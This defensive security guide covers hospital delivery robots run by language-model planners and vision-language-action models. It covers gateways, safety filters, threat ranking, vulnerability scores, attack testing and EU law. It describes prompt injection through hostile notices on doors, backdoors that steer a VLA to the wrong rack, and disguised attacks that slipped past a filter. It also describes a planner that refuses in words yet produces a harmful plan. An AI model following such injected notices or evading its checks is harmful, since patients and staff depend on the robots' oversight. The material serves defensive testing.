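A signed update can introduce the same faulty rule on all 40 robots. The hospital's staged release limits how many robots it affects at first, but only if someone tests the gateway after each update. Engineers can use a test program to send the gateway the valid command and the three invalid ones, then repeat the physical check with an obstacle in front of the robot. They should update the gateway and the safety controller on different days, so that one bad release can't disable both.

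The gateway may also crash. If the motion controller then keeps following the last approved velocity, the robot continues without any checks. A timer in the motion controller should stop the robot if no new approval arrives within, say, 0.2 s. At 1.2 m/s, the robot travels 0.24 m in that time, which increases the total stopping distance from 0.78 m to 1.02 m. The gateway should send the approval only after it completes a check, because a separate "still running" signal could continue while the checking program was stuck.

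Chepuri and Srivastava warn that the controller mustn't carry out the planner's raw command if the authorisation program crashes. They recommend requiring every command to pass through that program before it reaches the motors. They also suggest measuring how long the slowest 1% of decisions take, including while an attacker repeatedly sends invalid actions. A flood of skill calls could delay the next distance check, so the delivery robot should process velocities separately and limit how many skill calls it accepts each second.

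Rejection messages can also help an attacker. A message such as "speed too high: maximum 0.8" lets the planner correct a mistake, but it also lets someone who controls the planner learn the rules one at a time. The gateway can keep the full reason in its log and give the planner a short message. But the gateway shouldn't depend on the rules staying secret, because an attacker may learn them from another robot or a former employee.

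### Stopping, slowing and calling for help

A rejected command leaves the robot in the middle of a task. Stopping is usually right when somebody is too close or the gateway has failed. But Tsai and colleagues point out that cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. If the robot cancels a delivery while its arm is holding a rack over the corridor, it still has to put the rack somewhere safe.

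SafeGate stops at the first violation and rejects every later action. This prevents the planner from overriding the stop, but it could also prevent the robot from lowering the rack. Chepuri and Srivastava instead propose a small set of emergency actions that people authorise in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position or asking for help. For the delivery robot, this set could include "lower the arm slowly". Each action needs its own conditions, or an attacker could use a false emergency to move the arm.

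Slowing down helps when distances are uncertain. At 0.3 m/s, the robot needs only 0.075 + 0.03 = 0.105 m to stop. If dust reduces the scanner's range, the robot may be able to finish the trip safely at that speed. Slowing down doesn't help if the destination is unauthorised, because the robot would still deliver the samples to the wrong place.

A person can settle questions that the gateway can't, such as whether the laboratory has moved. But a nurse may take several minutes to reply, so before asking, the robot has to make itself safe by moving out of the way, if its grant allows it, and locking its drawers. If the nurse approves a new destination, the robot still needs a new grant, because a "yes" typed into a chat with the planner wouldn't pass the signature check.

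Driving the robot remotely may be harder for a technician than answering a question. If the gateway stopped the robot because its scans were false, the technician's screen may show false data too. Someone should go to the robot in person when its sensors disagree or the safety controller has stopped it. The hospital can allow remote driving for simpler problems, such as a box in front of a charging bay, with the same speed and distance checks as before.

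### What remains checkable with a VLA

When a VLA controls the arm, the gateway can still check the `pick_up` call against the grant, the place and the named rack. If all arm commands pass through the gateway, it can also check their position, speed and force, and keep the arm away from people.

One common method uses a *control barrier function*, a formula h(x) that is positive when the robot's state x is safe. For example, h could be the distance between the gripper and a patient minus 0.2 m. When the VLA proposes a movement u, the filter looks for the movement closest to u that keeps h at or above zero. If u would bring the gripper to within 0.1 m of the patient, the filter replaces it with a wider curve or a stop. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes one such filter, AEGIS, which is fast because it doesn't have to interpret language at every step.

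The arm has to touch the rack it picks up, so the filter must identify which object is the target. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the VLA's attention, the internal values that indicate which parts of the image influence its output. The filter then keeps the arm away from every other object. In tests with stationary obstacles, it reduced collisions sharply, and the task completion rate was about the same as with a simpler filter. But if a backdoor directs the VLA's attention to the wrong rack, the filter may treat that rack as the target and let the arm take it. On the delivery robot, the target should come from the grant and the barcode.

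The filter took an average of 49.3 ms per step. At 20 movements a second, only 50 ms are available for each, and the VLA needs about 30 ms, so the two have to run at the same time. The filter would be too slow to check each movement from a VLA that produces 50 a second.

Checking several movements together reduces that load. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a distance limit to a whole chunk of planned movements before the arm starts. In a demonstration on a physical robot, the filter made the arm go around a fragile bottle and still complete its task. But the check can become outdated while the chunk runs. Eight movements at 20 a second take 0.4 s, and a person walking at 1.2 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time. Between the filter's checks, the safety controller therefore has to keep measuring distance.

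None of these filters can detect that a smooth, gentle movement is taking the wrong patient's samples. After `pick_up` finishes, however, the gateway can compare the reading from the separate barcode scanner with the grant. If the two don't match, the gateway rejects the next `drive_to` call, and the robot stays in Ward 6 until a nurse removes the rack.

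## Ranking the threats

Someone will probably tape a misleading notice to a door on the delivery robot's route this year, which may send a rack of samples to the wrong room. A malicious update is far less likely but could give an attacker control of all 40 robots. If the hospital reduces each threat to one number, it may spend its money on the notices and neglect the updates.

### Six entries for each threat

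The hospital should record six things about each threat and keep them separate until the end.

| Entry | Notice on a door | Compromised update |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Paper, tape and a public corridor | The supplier's signing keys, or a way to alter files before signing |
| Frequency of exposure | Robots see 50 hostile notices a year (assumed) | 0.1% chance a year that a malicious release reaches the whole fleet (assumed) |
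| Chance of passing each barrier | Planner model 27% (borrowed); gateway 10% (assumed) | Already included in the 0.1% |
| Worst physical result | Samples or medicine in the wrong room | An attacker controls the wheels and arm, within the safety controller's limits |
| Robots reached | Those that pass the notice | Up to 40 |
| Recovery | Remove the notice and fetch the samples, perhaps within an hour | Replace keys and reinstall software on 40 robots, perhaps a week |

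For the first entry, the hospital can start with the six classes of attacker that Nagaraja and colleagues define, then add its own administrators and technicians, and the supplier's staff.

Exposure means how often the robots encounter an attack, whether or not it works. For notices, the robots can help measure exposure by logging any writing that isn't on the hospital's list of room names. Stolen keys are harder to count because a thief who copies a key file leaves the original in place.

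Each number needs a label showing whether the hospital measured it on its own robots, took it from someone else's experiment or assumed it. Sabouri grades sources similarly, with A for direct tests on four-legged robots, B for research on other machines such as cars and drones, and C for manufacturers' documents and vulnerability notices that lack independent validation. By that standard, the 27% would get a B at best for a delivery robot, because it comes from still pictures of a table.

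The worst physical result is hard to express as a number, so this entry should describe it in words. A 100 kg robot (an assumed mass) moving at 1.2 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½mv² = 72 J. Sabouri calculates 225 J for a 50 kg four-legged robot at 3 m/s and considers that enough to cause severe injury. But a robot that gently hands someone the wrong medicine could do more harm than a collision with either of these robots.

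With the entries complete, the team can rank the threats in four steps:

1. Put any threat last if no likely attacker has the access it needs, and write down that assumption.
2. Rank threats that give an attacker control of a robot above those that only make it do the wrong task within its limits.
3. Among threats with similar results, compare the expected numbers per year.
4. Repeat the comparison with the lowest and highest plausible inputs. If the order changes, look for better evidence on the input that changed it.

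The second step requires judgement. If the robots carry drugs that could kill the wrong patient, and the safety controller limits the robots' speed, the team could reasonably rank a false medicine order as highly as a hijacked robot.

### Expected wrong actions from notices

If the robots see 50 hostile notices a year, 27% of them change the plan and 10% of the changed plans pass the gateway, the expected number of wrong actions is

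50 × 0.27 × 0.10 = 1.35 a year.

The 27% is the rate Samarakoon and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, and the other two inputs are invented. With the 5% they measured for Qwen, the result would be 0.25.

The 10% has to be the gateway's failure rate for plans that notices have changed. Suppose the engineers measured it with a mixture of faulty plans, many of which were easy to reject because they had excessive speeds or unlisted destinations. A notice might produce plans that look more ordinary, such as a handover at a door that is approved but wrong. If the gateway passed 60% of those, the expected number would be 8.1. If the gateway also relied on a scene description that the notice had corrupted, it might pass every changed plan, and the number would rise to 13.5.

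A planner and its checker can share a weakness, so Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how independent a defence is. For the hospital, that means testing the planner and gateway together with real notices, because multiplying failure rates from separate tests could understate the risk by a factor of six or ten.

Failures can also cluster without changing the average. If the 50 sightings are independent, the chance of at least one wrong action in a year is 1 − 0.973⁵⁰, or about 75%, and there will most often be one or two. Suppose instead that all 50 are sightings of the same notice, which either gets past both barriers every time or never does. The chance of any wrong action is then 2.7%, but if it happens once, it will happen all 50 times. The average is 1.35 in both cases. Staff would presumably remove the notice long before the fiftieth mistake, so quick reporting would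 be much more valuable in the second case.

### Expected robots lost to an update

For the compromised update, the calculation is

0.001 × 40 = 0.04 compromised robots a year.

On these assumptions, the hospital would lose all 40 robots in one year out of 1,000 and none in the other 999. Forty separate thefts, each with a 0.1% chance a year of giving an attacker one robot, would produce the same expected loss of 0.04 robots a year. The chance of losing any robot would then be about 3.9% a year, but if the hospital lost any, it would almost always lose just one and could keep working with the other 39.

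Dividing 1.35 by 0.04 doesn't show that notices are 34 times as serious, because the first number counts wrong actions and the second counts robots. Each robot makes 25 deliveries a day, and an attacker who controls it could make them all go wrong. Each day of control therefore adds 0.04 × 25 = 1 to the expected number of wrong deliveries a year. The update overtakes the notices if the attacker keeps control for more than 1.35 days, and after a week its total is 7. The order depends on how quickly staff detect the attack and recover, which neither product includes.

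This comparison still counts only wrong deliveries. An attacker in control could also block a fire exit, watch patients through the cameras or drive the robot at people as fast as the safety controller allows.

Rating scales don't solve the problem. Suppose the hospital scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The notice might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and the update the reverse, so both would get 5. But the hospital would respond to the notice with a list of permitted sign effects and to the update with separate signing keys.

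### Vulnerability scores

Vulnerability notices usually come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) cautions that the base score measures severity, not risk. The base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't account for how many of a hospital's robots have it or who can reach them.

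In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018), Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues argued that CVSS was unsuitable for robots and proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). They compared it with CVSS version 3.0, which, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, adds two parts:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

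impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

The four factors in exploitability are weights for the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges required and whether a user must help. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is the sum, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. RVSS multiplies exploitability by a weight for the flaw's age and adds 1.2H inside the square brackets, where H is the physical hazard.

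One of their examples is a flaw in robots made by Robotis, which accepted movement commands over the network without checking who sent them.

| Part of the score | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's route | Any network: 0.85 | Nearby network and restricted physical access: 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.248 |
| Age of the flaw | Not counted | One to three years: 1.2 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.36 |
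| Physical hazard | Not counted | To the surroundings: 0.15 |
| Impact | 5.18 | 6.33 |
| Final score | 9.1, critical | 7.7, high |

RVSS gives the lower score because an attacker would probably need physical access to add a wireless connection, and because most of the affected robots were toys or educational models. The score is sensitive to small choices. If the assessors had decided that the robot could hurt a person, H would be 0.35 and the score would be 9.3. Their paper also gives the age weight as 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in different places, and only 1.2 produces the published score of 7.7.

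RVSS suits a robot in a public corridor better than CVSS 3.0, which gives physical access a weight of only 0.2 on the assumption that machines stand in guarded rooms. RVSS uses 0.62 for robots in public places, 0.4 for those in restricted areas and 0.2 for isolated ones. A flaw in the delivery robot's USB port would therefore score higher on a ward than in a locked workshop.

Flaws that pose very different levels of danger can receive the same maximum score. A flaw in the VGo telepresence robot scores 8.8 under CVSS and 10 under RVSS, although Mayoral Vilches and colleagues consider that robot to pose little danger. A flaw that could disable the safety mechanisms of Universal Robots' industrial arms also scores 10. The age weight is questionable too. It penalises manufacturers that leave flaws unfixed, but a flaw doesn't become easier to exploit when it reaches three years old.

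CVSS has changed since that comparison. SecurityWeek reported that version 4.0 added safety to both its supplemental and its environmental measures. The supplemental measures also cover whether an attack can be automated and how well a system recovers, which roughly match the hospital's entries for robots reached and recovery. However, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, supplemental measures don't affect the final score. A hospital that wants physical harm to affect the score has to assess that harm for its own robots under the environmental measures.

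Assessors can also score the same flaw differently. Enginsight's *CVE-2020-10272* lists two scores for a flaw in mobile robots made by MiR, 9.8 from NIST and 10 from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the RVSS team worked. NIST and Alias Robotics disagreed about whether the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component. MiR's *PSA-004*, an advisory on this flaw and a related one, gives a CVSS score of 9.8 but rates the customer's risk separately, as critical for the robots and high for the fleet software.

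CISA's assessment of the most serious flaw in the Aethon hospital robots' server is closer to the hospital's six entries. GCVE's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022) includes three judgements that CISA made in April 2025: no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and a partial technical impact. "Partial" is surprising, because the flaw's 9.8 score is based on high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and CISA warned in its own advisory that an attacker could take control of the robots. Because the three judgements are listed separately, a reader can at least see which one to question.

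Each score also covers only one flaw. Another flaw in the Aethon server, which let a stranger create administrator accounts, scored only 8.2. Such an account might be another way to control the robots, depending on what an administrator can do. The hospital should rank complete paths to the robots and use the individual scores to decide which patches to examine first.

### Research attention and flaws in sold robots

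The number of papers about a threat is a poor measure of how often the threat occurs. Liu and colleagues surveyed 58 attack records and 61 defence records, and a record can belong to several categories.

| Where the attack enters or has an effect | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor signals | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Model and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
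| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Readable content in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Context, memory and retrieval | 2 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues warn against ranking threats by these counts, which would lead the hospital to treat sensor attacks as nearly 15 times as important as false ward rules. Sensor and action attacks are studied often partly because many researchers work on VLAs, which account for 25 of the attack records, and because images and movements are relatively easy to turn into measurable tests. The delivery robot retrieves ward rules and sends ROS 2 messages on every trip, even if few papers study attacks on them. A low count doesn't show that a threat is serious either, since researchers may have ignored it because it rarely works.

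The counts also depend on classification. Liu and colleagues list BALD, the attack that adds a poisoned passage to a robot's knowledge database, under the supply chain, user instructions and the robot's record of the world. Classifying it under retrieval would have raised the number of retrieval records from two to three.

The 58 records include none of the vulnerability notices for Aethon, MiR or Unitree robots, although those notices describe products already sold to customers. NVD's *CVE-2020-10272* explains that MiR robots used standard ROS packages that exposed the robot's network of programs without authentication. Anyone on the internal wired or wireless network could take control of the robot without influencing a language model.

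Laboratory attacks and product flaws inform different entries in the hospital's record. An experiment with notices gives a success rate per attempt under conditions the researchers chose. The MiR notice shows that a barrier was missing, so an attacker who could reach the network had little left to overcome. Neither shows how many people will attempt an attack. When CISA published its advisory on the Aethon flaws, it knew of no public exploit targeting them, and their severity was not evidence that attackers were using them.

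A product flaw also has a clearer remedy. Aethon fixed its server in version 24 and checked that every site had active firewalls and up-to-date software. A hospital can verify a version number in minutes, but no update can make a planner model ignore every hostile notice. The hospital should therefore fix a known flaw that attackers can reach before refining the 27% figure, even if the flaw has no measured attack rate.

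### Rankings for three deployments

In these rankings, a forged request is a task that someone orders without authority, for example from a nurse's unlocked phone. Stolen credentials are keys or maintenance logins that let a thief change a robot's software or settings. The rankings are for the hospital with its mission grants and controller gateway in place, and for the laboratory with one experimental robot that has weaker checks.

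| Deployment | Order, most urgent first | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated laboratory | Compromised updates, forged requests, scene text, stolen credentials | Remote access would move credentials to the top; using only reviewed software would move updates down |
| Public hospital | Compromised updates, stolen credentials, forged requests, scene text | A stolen login that reaches more than four robots would move credentials above updates; a weak gateway would move scene text above forged requests |
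| Remotely managed fleet | Stolen credentials, compromised updates, forged requests, scene text | Logins that each reach fewer than four robots would move updates above credentials |

In the *isolated laboratory*, outsiders can't reach the robot, but researchers often install ROS packages and models from strangers, so a malicious file is the most likely way for an attacker to gain control. The second threat is a colleague entering a command from an unlocked computer while someone is standing beside the arm. Scene text comes third because few visitors could put up a hostile notice, though a lab that studies prompt injection may have some left over from earlier experiments. Stolen credentials come last because a thief outside the room can't use them.

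That last judgement holds only if the robot is really isolated. An attacker in the next room might still reach a robot with a Bluetooth flaw like the one in UniPwn, even if its network cable is unplugged. If the researchers build everything from reviewed source code and train their own models, updates could rank below forged requests.

The *public hospital* assumes a 1% chance each year that someone steals and uses a maintenance login. It also assumes that the login, which works only on the internal network, reaches two robots before staff disable it. The expected number of compromised robots per year is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, half the 0.04 for updates. Stolen logins would rank above updates if the thief could reach more than 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 robots, or if the supplier showed that a compromised update is less than half as likely as the hospital assumed. Since both probabilities are guesses, the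 hospital should protect the signing keys and the logins at the same time rather than wait for a more precise ranking.

Forged requests and scene text rank lower because they limit the attacker to the robot's permitted tasks. If people forge ten requests a year and half succeed, the hospital can expect five wrong deliveries, compared with 1.35 from notices. The gateway can't stop a forged request that has a valid grant. If the hospital required a badge tap that stopped 90% of all forged requests, the expected number of wrong deliveries would fall to one, and scene text would move into third place. Without an effective gateway, the notices would cause 13.5 wrong actions and rank above forged requests even without the badge tap.

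The *remotely managed fleet* has the same 40 robots and corridors, but the supplier's staff log in over the internet. If one login reaches every robot, a 1% chance of theft gives an expected 0.4 compromised robots, ten times the figure for updates. The thief doesn't need to enter the building, and if the supplier uses the same login for several hospitals, the theft could affect all their fleets. Limiting each login to one robot would reduce the expected number to 0.01, and updates would then rank first.

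A hospital's fleet may be remotely reachable even if nobody planned it. HealthITSecurity reported that the hospital where Cynerio studied the Aethon robots had kept them off the internet, but that Cynerio found several other US hospitals that had connected theirs, where attackers could exploit the flaws remotely. The robots and the 9.8 score were the same at every site, so the hospital should check which of its robots and servers are reachable from the internet before it accepts the threat ranking for an internal network.

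## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

The hospital's ranking depends on several invented numbers, such as the 10% chance that the gateway lets through a plan that a notice has changed. Engineers can measure that chance by putting up notices and counting how often the gateway lets the changed plans through. Testing can't show how many notices visitors will put up next year, so that number remains an assumption.

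### From a threat to a test

Before running a test, the team should write down where the attack enters, what access the tester gets, which barrier should stop it, what to count and which result is a pass. If the team chooses the pass criterion afterwards, it may settle for whatever result it got. The hospital's four highest-ranked threats could lead to these tests:

| Threat | Entry point and access | Expected barrier | Result to measure | Pass criterion |
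|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised update | Update server; one of the three targets keys | The robot requires two targets signatures | Whether the robot installs the file | It rejects the file and alerts staff |
| Stolen credentials | Internal network; one technician's login | Staff notice and disable the login | Robots reached before then | At most two, as the ranking assumes |
| Forged request | A nurse's unlocked phone; no badge | A badge tap for medicine orders | Orders that the task server signs | No medicine order |
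| Scene text | Laboratory door; paper and tape | The controller gateway | Trips that end in the wrong room | None in 299 trials |

Signature and badge checks are ordinary software that should give the same answer each time, so repeating one test 100 times adds little. Varying the case is more useful, for example by using an expired timestamp or two signatures from the same key. The tester should also confirm that the robot installs the same file when it has both signatures. Without that check, the robot might have rejected the file because the download was damaged. The scene-text test needs many trials because a planner model's answers vary.

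### Counting success at each stage

Liu and colleagues divide an attack on a robot into four stages: the model accepts the malicious instruction, the plan changes, the system produces an executable action, and something happens in the world. They recommend reporting at least two rates over N trials:

plan success rate = (trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal) / N,

execution success rate = (trials in which the final state of the world meets it) / N.

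Suppose the hospital tests a notice that redirects samples to a store room 200 times, with these invented results:

| Stage | What counts as success for the attacker | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reply accepts the notice as an instruction | 70 |
| Plan | The plan names the store room | 54 |
| Command | The gateway passes the `drive_to` call | 5 |
| Motion | The robot reaches the store room | 4 |

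The plan success rate is 27% and the execution success rate is 2%. The gateway stopped 49 of the 54 changed plans. In another trial, the robot failed to arrive because someone had shut a door on the route. The team shouldn't credit that failure to a defence, because the door may be open next time.

Engineers have to count results at every stage directly, because a model can refuse in words and still produce a harmful plan. An attacker who publishes on `/cmd_vel` bypasses the model, the plan and the gateway, so only the count at the motion stage applies to that attack.

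### From recordings to a moving robot

Liu and colleagues recommend starting in a simulator, then passing attacks through real sensors, and finally testing a complete robot. The hospital can add a cheaper step at the beginning:

1. Recorded inputs: software sends saved prompts and camera images to the planner and gateway. At three seconds a trial, 1,000 trials take 50 minutes.
2. Simulation: the complete software drives a simulated robot, which can reveal how one mistake leads to the next. Simulators often idealise vision, movement, network delays and safety stops.
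3. A parked robot: with the motors off, testers show printed notices to the camera at different distances, angles and light levels.
4. A slow robot: it drives at 0.3 m/s in a closed corridor with dummy samples and foam figures in place of people. A stop button cuts the motor power without relying on the software under test.

A 100 kg robot has 4.5 J of kinetic energy at 0.3 m/s, compared with 72 J at full speed. Testers should check the stop button first. At five minutes each, 299 trials with the moving robot would take about 25 hours, so the hospital could run most attacks on recordings and repeat the successful ones on the robot.

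A safety controller that reacts too late to be safe at full speed might still pass a slow test, because the robot needs 0.105 m to stop from 0.3 m/s but 0.78 m from 1.2 m/s. The team needs at least one full-speed test with a foam figure and no people in the corridor. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly hardware interlocks respond, and how often and how fast a robot's fallback routines succeed after a deliberate fault. On the delivery robot, a tester could unplug the laser scanner during a trip and time how long the wheels keep turning.

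### How many trials are enough

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it never succeeds in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a successful attack | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
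| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One success in 100 trials raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%. To support the assumption that the gateway passes at most 10% of changed plans, the engineers need to test 29 changed plans and find that the gateway passes none of them. If notices change 27% of plans, getting 29 changed plans takes about 107 trials.

Small samples can also make an attack look more successful than it is. One attack Dorzhiev tested succeeded in all of the first five runs but in only 61 of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 71%. If the true rate were 61%, five runs would all succeed about 8% of the time. He had chosen settings that should make the models' answers repeatable, but the hosted models' answers still varied. He recommends at least 100 runs, which is reasonable for measuring a common failure but too few to show that a dangerous one is rare.

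The formula assumes independent trials. If testers use 20 notices five times each and none succeeds, the 3% bound applies only to those 20 notices. For an untested notice, the sample size is 20, so the bound is 14%. The 14% bound also assumes that an attacker's notice would resemble the ones in the test.

### Attacks that aren't on the list

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look safer than it is, as happened with Dorzhiev's filter. The filter blocked every attack it was designed for, but disguised attacks succeeded in 58 of 570 trials. All 58 successes came from two of the 19 disguises, one of which worked in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 28 of 30. Attacks using three more disguises got past the filter, but the robot's model didn't follow them. If Dorzhiev had left the two successful disguises off his list, he would have recorded no successful attacks in 510 trials.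 The formula would then have put the attack success rate below 0.6%, although an attacker who knew the two disguises would have succeeded nearly every time.

The hospital should keep a fixed list for comparing one software release with the next. To judge how strong a defence is, it also needs testers who know the rules and can change their attack after each reply. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how many queries an attack takes and what access it requires. A limit on repeated requests may help if a tester needs 400 attempts to mislead the planner, but not if the second attempt works.

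Each new successful attack goes on the fixed list. Once the engineers have corrected the weakness it exploited, it can no longer show how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks, so the next round of testing needs new ones.

Testers must also use the version of the filter that runs on the robots. An earlier evaluation by Dorzhiev used a simplified copy and gave a failure rate of 52.6%, five times the corrected figure.

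### False stops and completed deliveries

A robot that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, so Liu and colleagues want researchers to also report success on ordinary tasks, false stops, delay and recovery.

Suppose defence A misses 2% of hostile notices and stops 5% of ordinary deliveries, while defence B misses 5% of hostile notices and stops 0.2% of ordinary deliveries. With 50 hostile notices a year, A prevents 1.5 more wrong actions than B, but with 1,000 ordinary deliveries a day, it causes 48 more false stops every day. Staff would probably start carrying urgent samples themselves or look for a way to switch A off.

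Measuring false-stop rates also requires large samples. Dorzhiev's filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but the true rate could still be 14%, or about 140 wrongly blocked deliveries a day at the hospital.

The team should test attacks on tasks the robot reliably completes when it isn't under attack. If the robot already drops one rack in five, an attack meant to make it drop racks would appear to succeed 20% of the time even if the attack had no effect.

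### Records for tracing a wrong delivery

If a rack of blood samples turns up in the store room, an investigator trying to find out why needs records from every stage of the mission, linked by the mission number and a common clock.

| Record | What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mission grant | The signed grant and the account behind it | Did anyone authorise the store room? |
| Prompt and sources | The full text, with the source and version of each passage | Did a notice or a ward rule mention it? |
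| Model version | The provider's version name and the robot's software release | Had the model changed since the last tests? |
| Proposed action | The plan and each skill call | Did the planner ask for the store room? |
| Gateway decision | The result of each check and the version of the rules | Which check allowed it? |
| Sensor state | Position, distances and the image used for the decision | Did the gateway have false information? |
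| Motion | Velocity commands, wheel movement and safety stops | Did the robot do what the gateway approved? |

If the gateway approved a trip to laboratory reception but the robot drove to the store room, the investigator can look for a wrong map, a false position or a program that bypassed the gateway. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how well engineers can trace a robot's actions back to its inputs. The hospital could test this each month by asking someone to reconstruct 20 randomly chosen deliveries from the records alone.

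An attacker who controls the robot may try to alter its log. A *hash chain* makes this detectable. For each record rᵢ, the software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where H is a hash function, so changing one record changes every later hash. The robot sends its latest hash each minute to a server where robots can add entries but not edit them. If an attacker takes over at 14:20, they can write false records from then on, but they can't secretly change anything the 14:19 hash covers. The safety controller has no network connection, so a technician has to copy its log by cable.

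These records can contain a lot of patient data. A 2.5-minute trip produces about 4.1 GB of uncompressed video, much of it showing people in corridors. The robot could keep one image for each planner decision and save the last 30 seconds of video only after a safety stop or a reported incident. Software can replace patients' names with codes and store the key on another server that only a few investigators can access.

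The hospital also has to delete personal data without breaking the chain. The chain can hold a hash of each image instead of the image, so staff can delete the image after 30 days and leave the hash. Someone could work out a short entry, such as a name, from its hash by hashing likely names until one matched, so the software should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it and delete that number along with the entry. Model versions and gateway decisions contain little personal data, so the hospital can keep them for years in case someone discovers a backdoor late.

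### What European law requires

Two EU laws are especially relevant to a delivery robot sold in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers the security of products with digital elements. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the safety of machines. The duties described here fall mainly on the manufacturer, but a hospital that builds robots for its own use also counts as a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation.

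| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of Directive 2006/42/EC |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

The last date comes from an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

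Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. After learning of such an event, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers file through a web form, so the supplier should register before it has anything to report.

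Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains what triggers these duties. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. A previously unknown flaw with no sign of malicious use doesn't trigger a report by itself. An attacker taking over the channel for security updates would count as a severe incident. It is less clear whether a notice that misleads the planner model would count as an exploited flaw.

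The manufacturer becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment. The hospital's logs may contain the first evidence, so the contract should set a deadline for staff to pass it on. As Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes, the manufacturer must also notify affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

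The reporting duties cover robots already on the market, but the act's other duties apply to robots placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them. For newer robots, the manufacturer must maintain a cybersecurity risk assessment throughout the support period and manage vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* says that a cloud service counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. That could include the delivery robot's planner model. Medical devices are exempt, so the supplier has to check how the law classifies the robot. A robot that only carries samples is probably not a medical device.

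The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment that covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and, for machines whose behaviour evolves, the changes the manufacturer can foresee. Connecting another device, such as a technician's laptop, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed for the tests, so the hospital can ask for the supplier's test procedure for the safety controller. A machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function, such as stopping for people, falls into a category with specific conformity assessment procedures. The delivery robot avoids those procedures if its safety controller uses no such system.

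Standards help suppliers meet such requirements, but are usually binding only through a law or a contract. The draft European standard prEN 50742, *Safety of machinery*, covers protection against corruption of a machine's software and data, including a tracing log. It refers to three parts of IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial automation: 3-3 for whole systems, 4-1 for the supplier's development process and 4-2 for components. ISO 10218:2025 is a safety standard for industrial robots, so a supplier that cites it for a robot on a hospital ward should explain which clauses apply. Conformity with these standards wouldn't replace tests of how the robot responds to an attacker.

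### Changes that reopen the analysis

A risk assessment that was correct when the robots arrived can be out of date a month later, so the hospital should list the changes that require a review and the tests to run for each.

| Change | Assumption that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New planner model or version | The measured rate at which it follows notices and false rules | Recorded inputs, then the notice tests |
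| New skill | The gateway has a suitable rule for every action | Valid and invalid calls to the gateway |
| New document source | Only known staff can write what the robot retrieves | Write permissions and false-rule tests |
| New site | Who can reach the robots, and which signs they pass | Network, notice and position tests |
| New remote link | A thief with a login must be inside the building | Login, replay and revocation tests |

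Anything the original analysis left out should also trigger a review if it becomes relevant. Nagaraja and colleagues leave out supply-chain attacks on the planner because the model is rented, but that reason would no longer apply if the hospital moved its planner to its own server. A single-robot analysis like theirs would also become incomplete once robots began sharing notes about closed corridors.

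Some digital changes have legal consequences too. Under the Machinery Regulation, a *substantial modification* is one that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Raising the hospital robot's top speed from 1.2 to 2 m/s could well qualify if the hospital had to add a scanner and change the safety controller, but adding a corridor rule almost certainly wouldn't.

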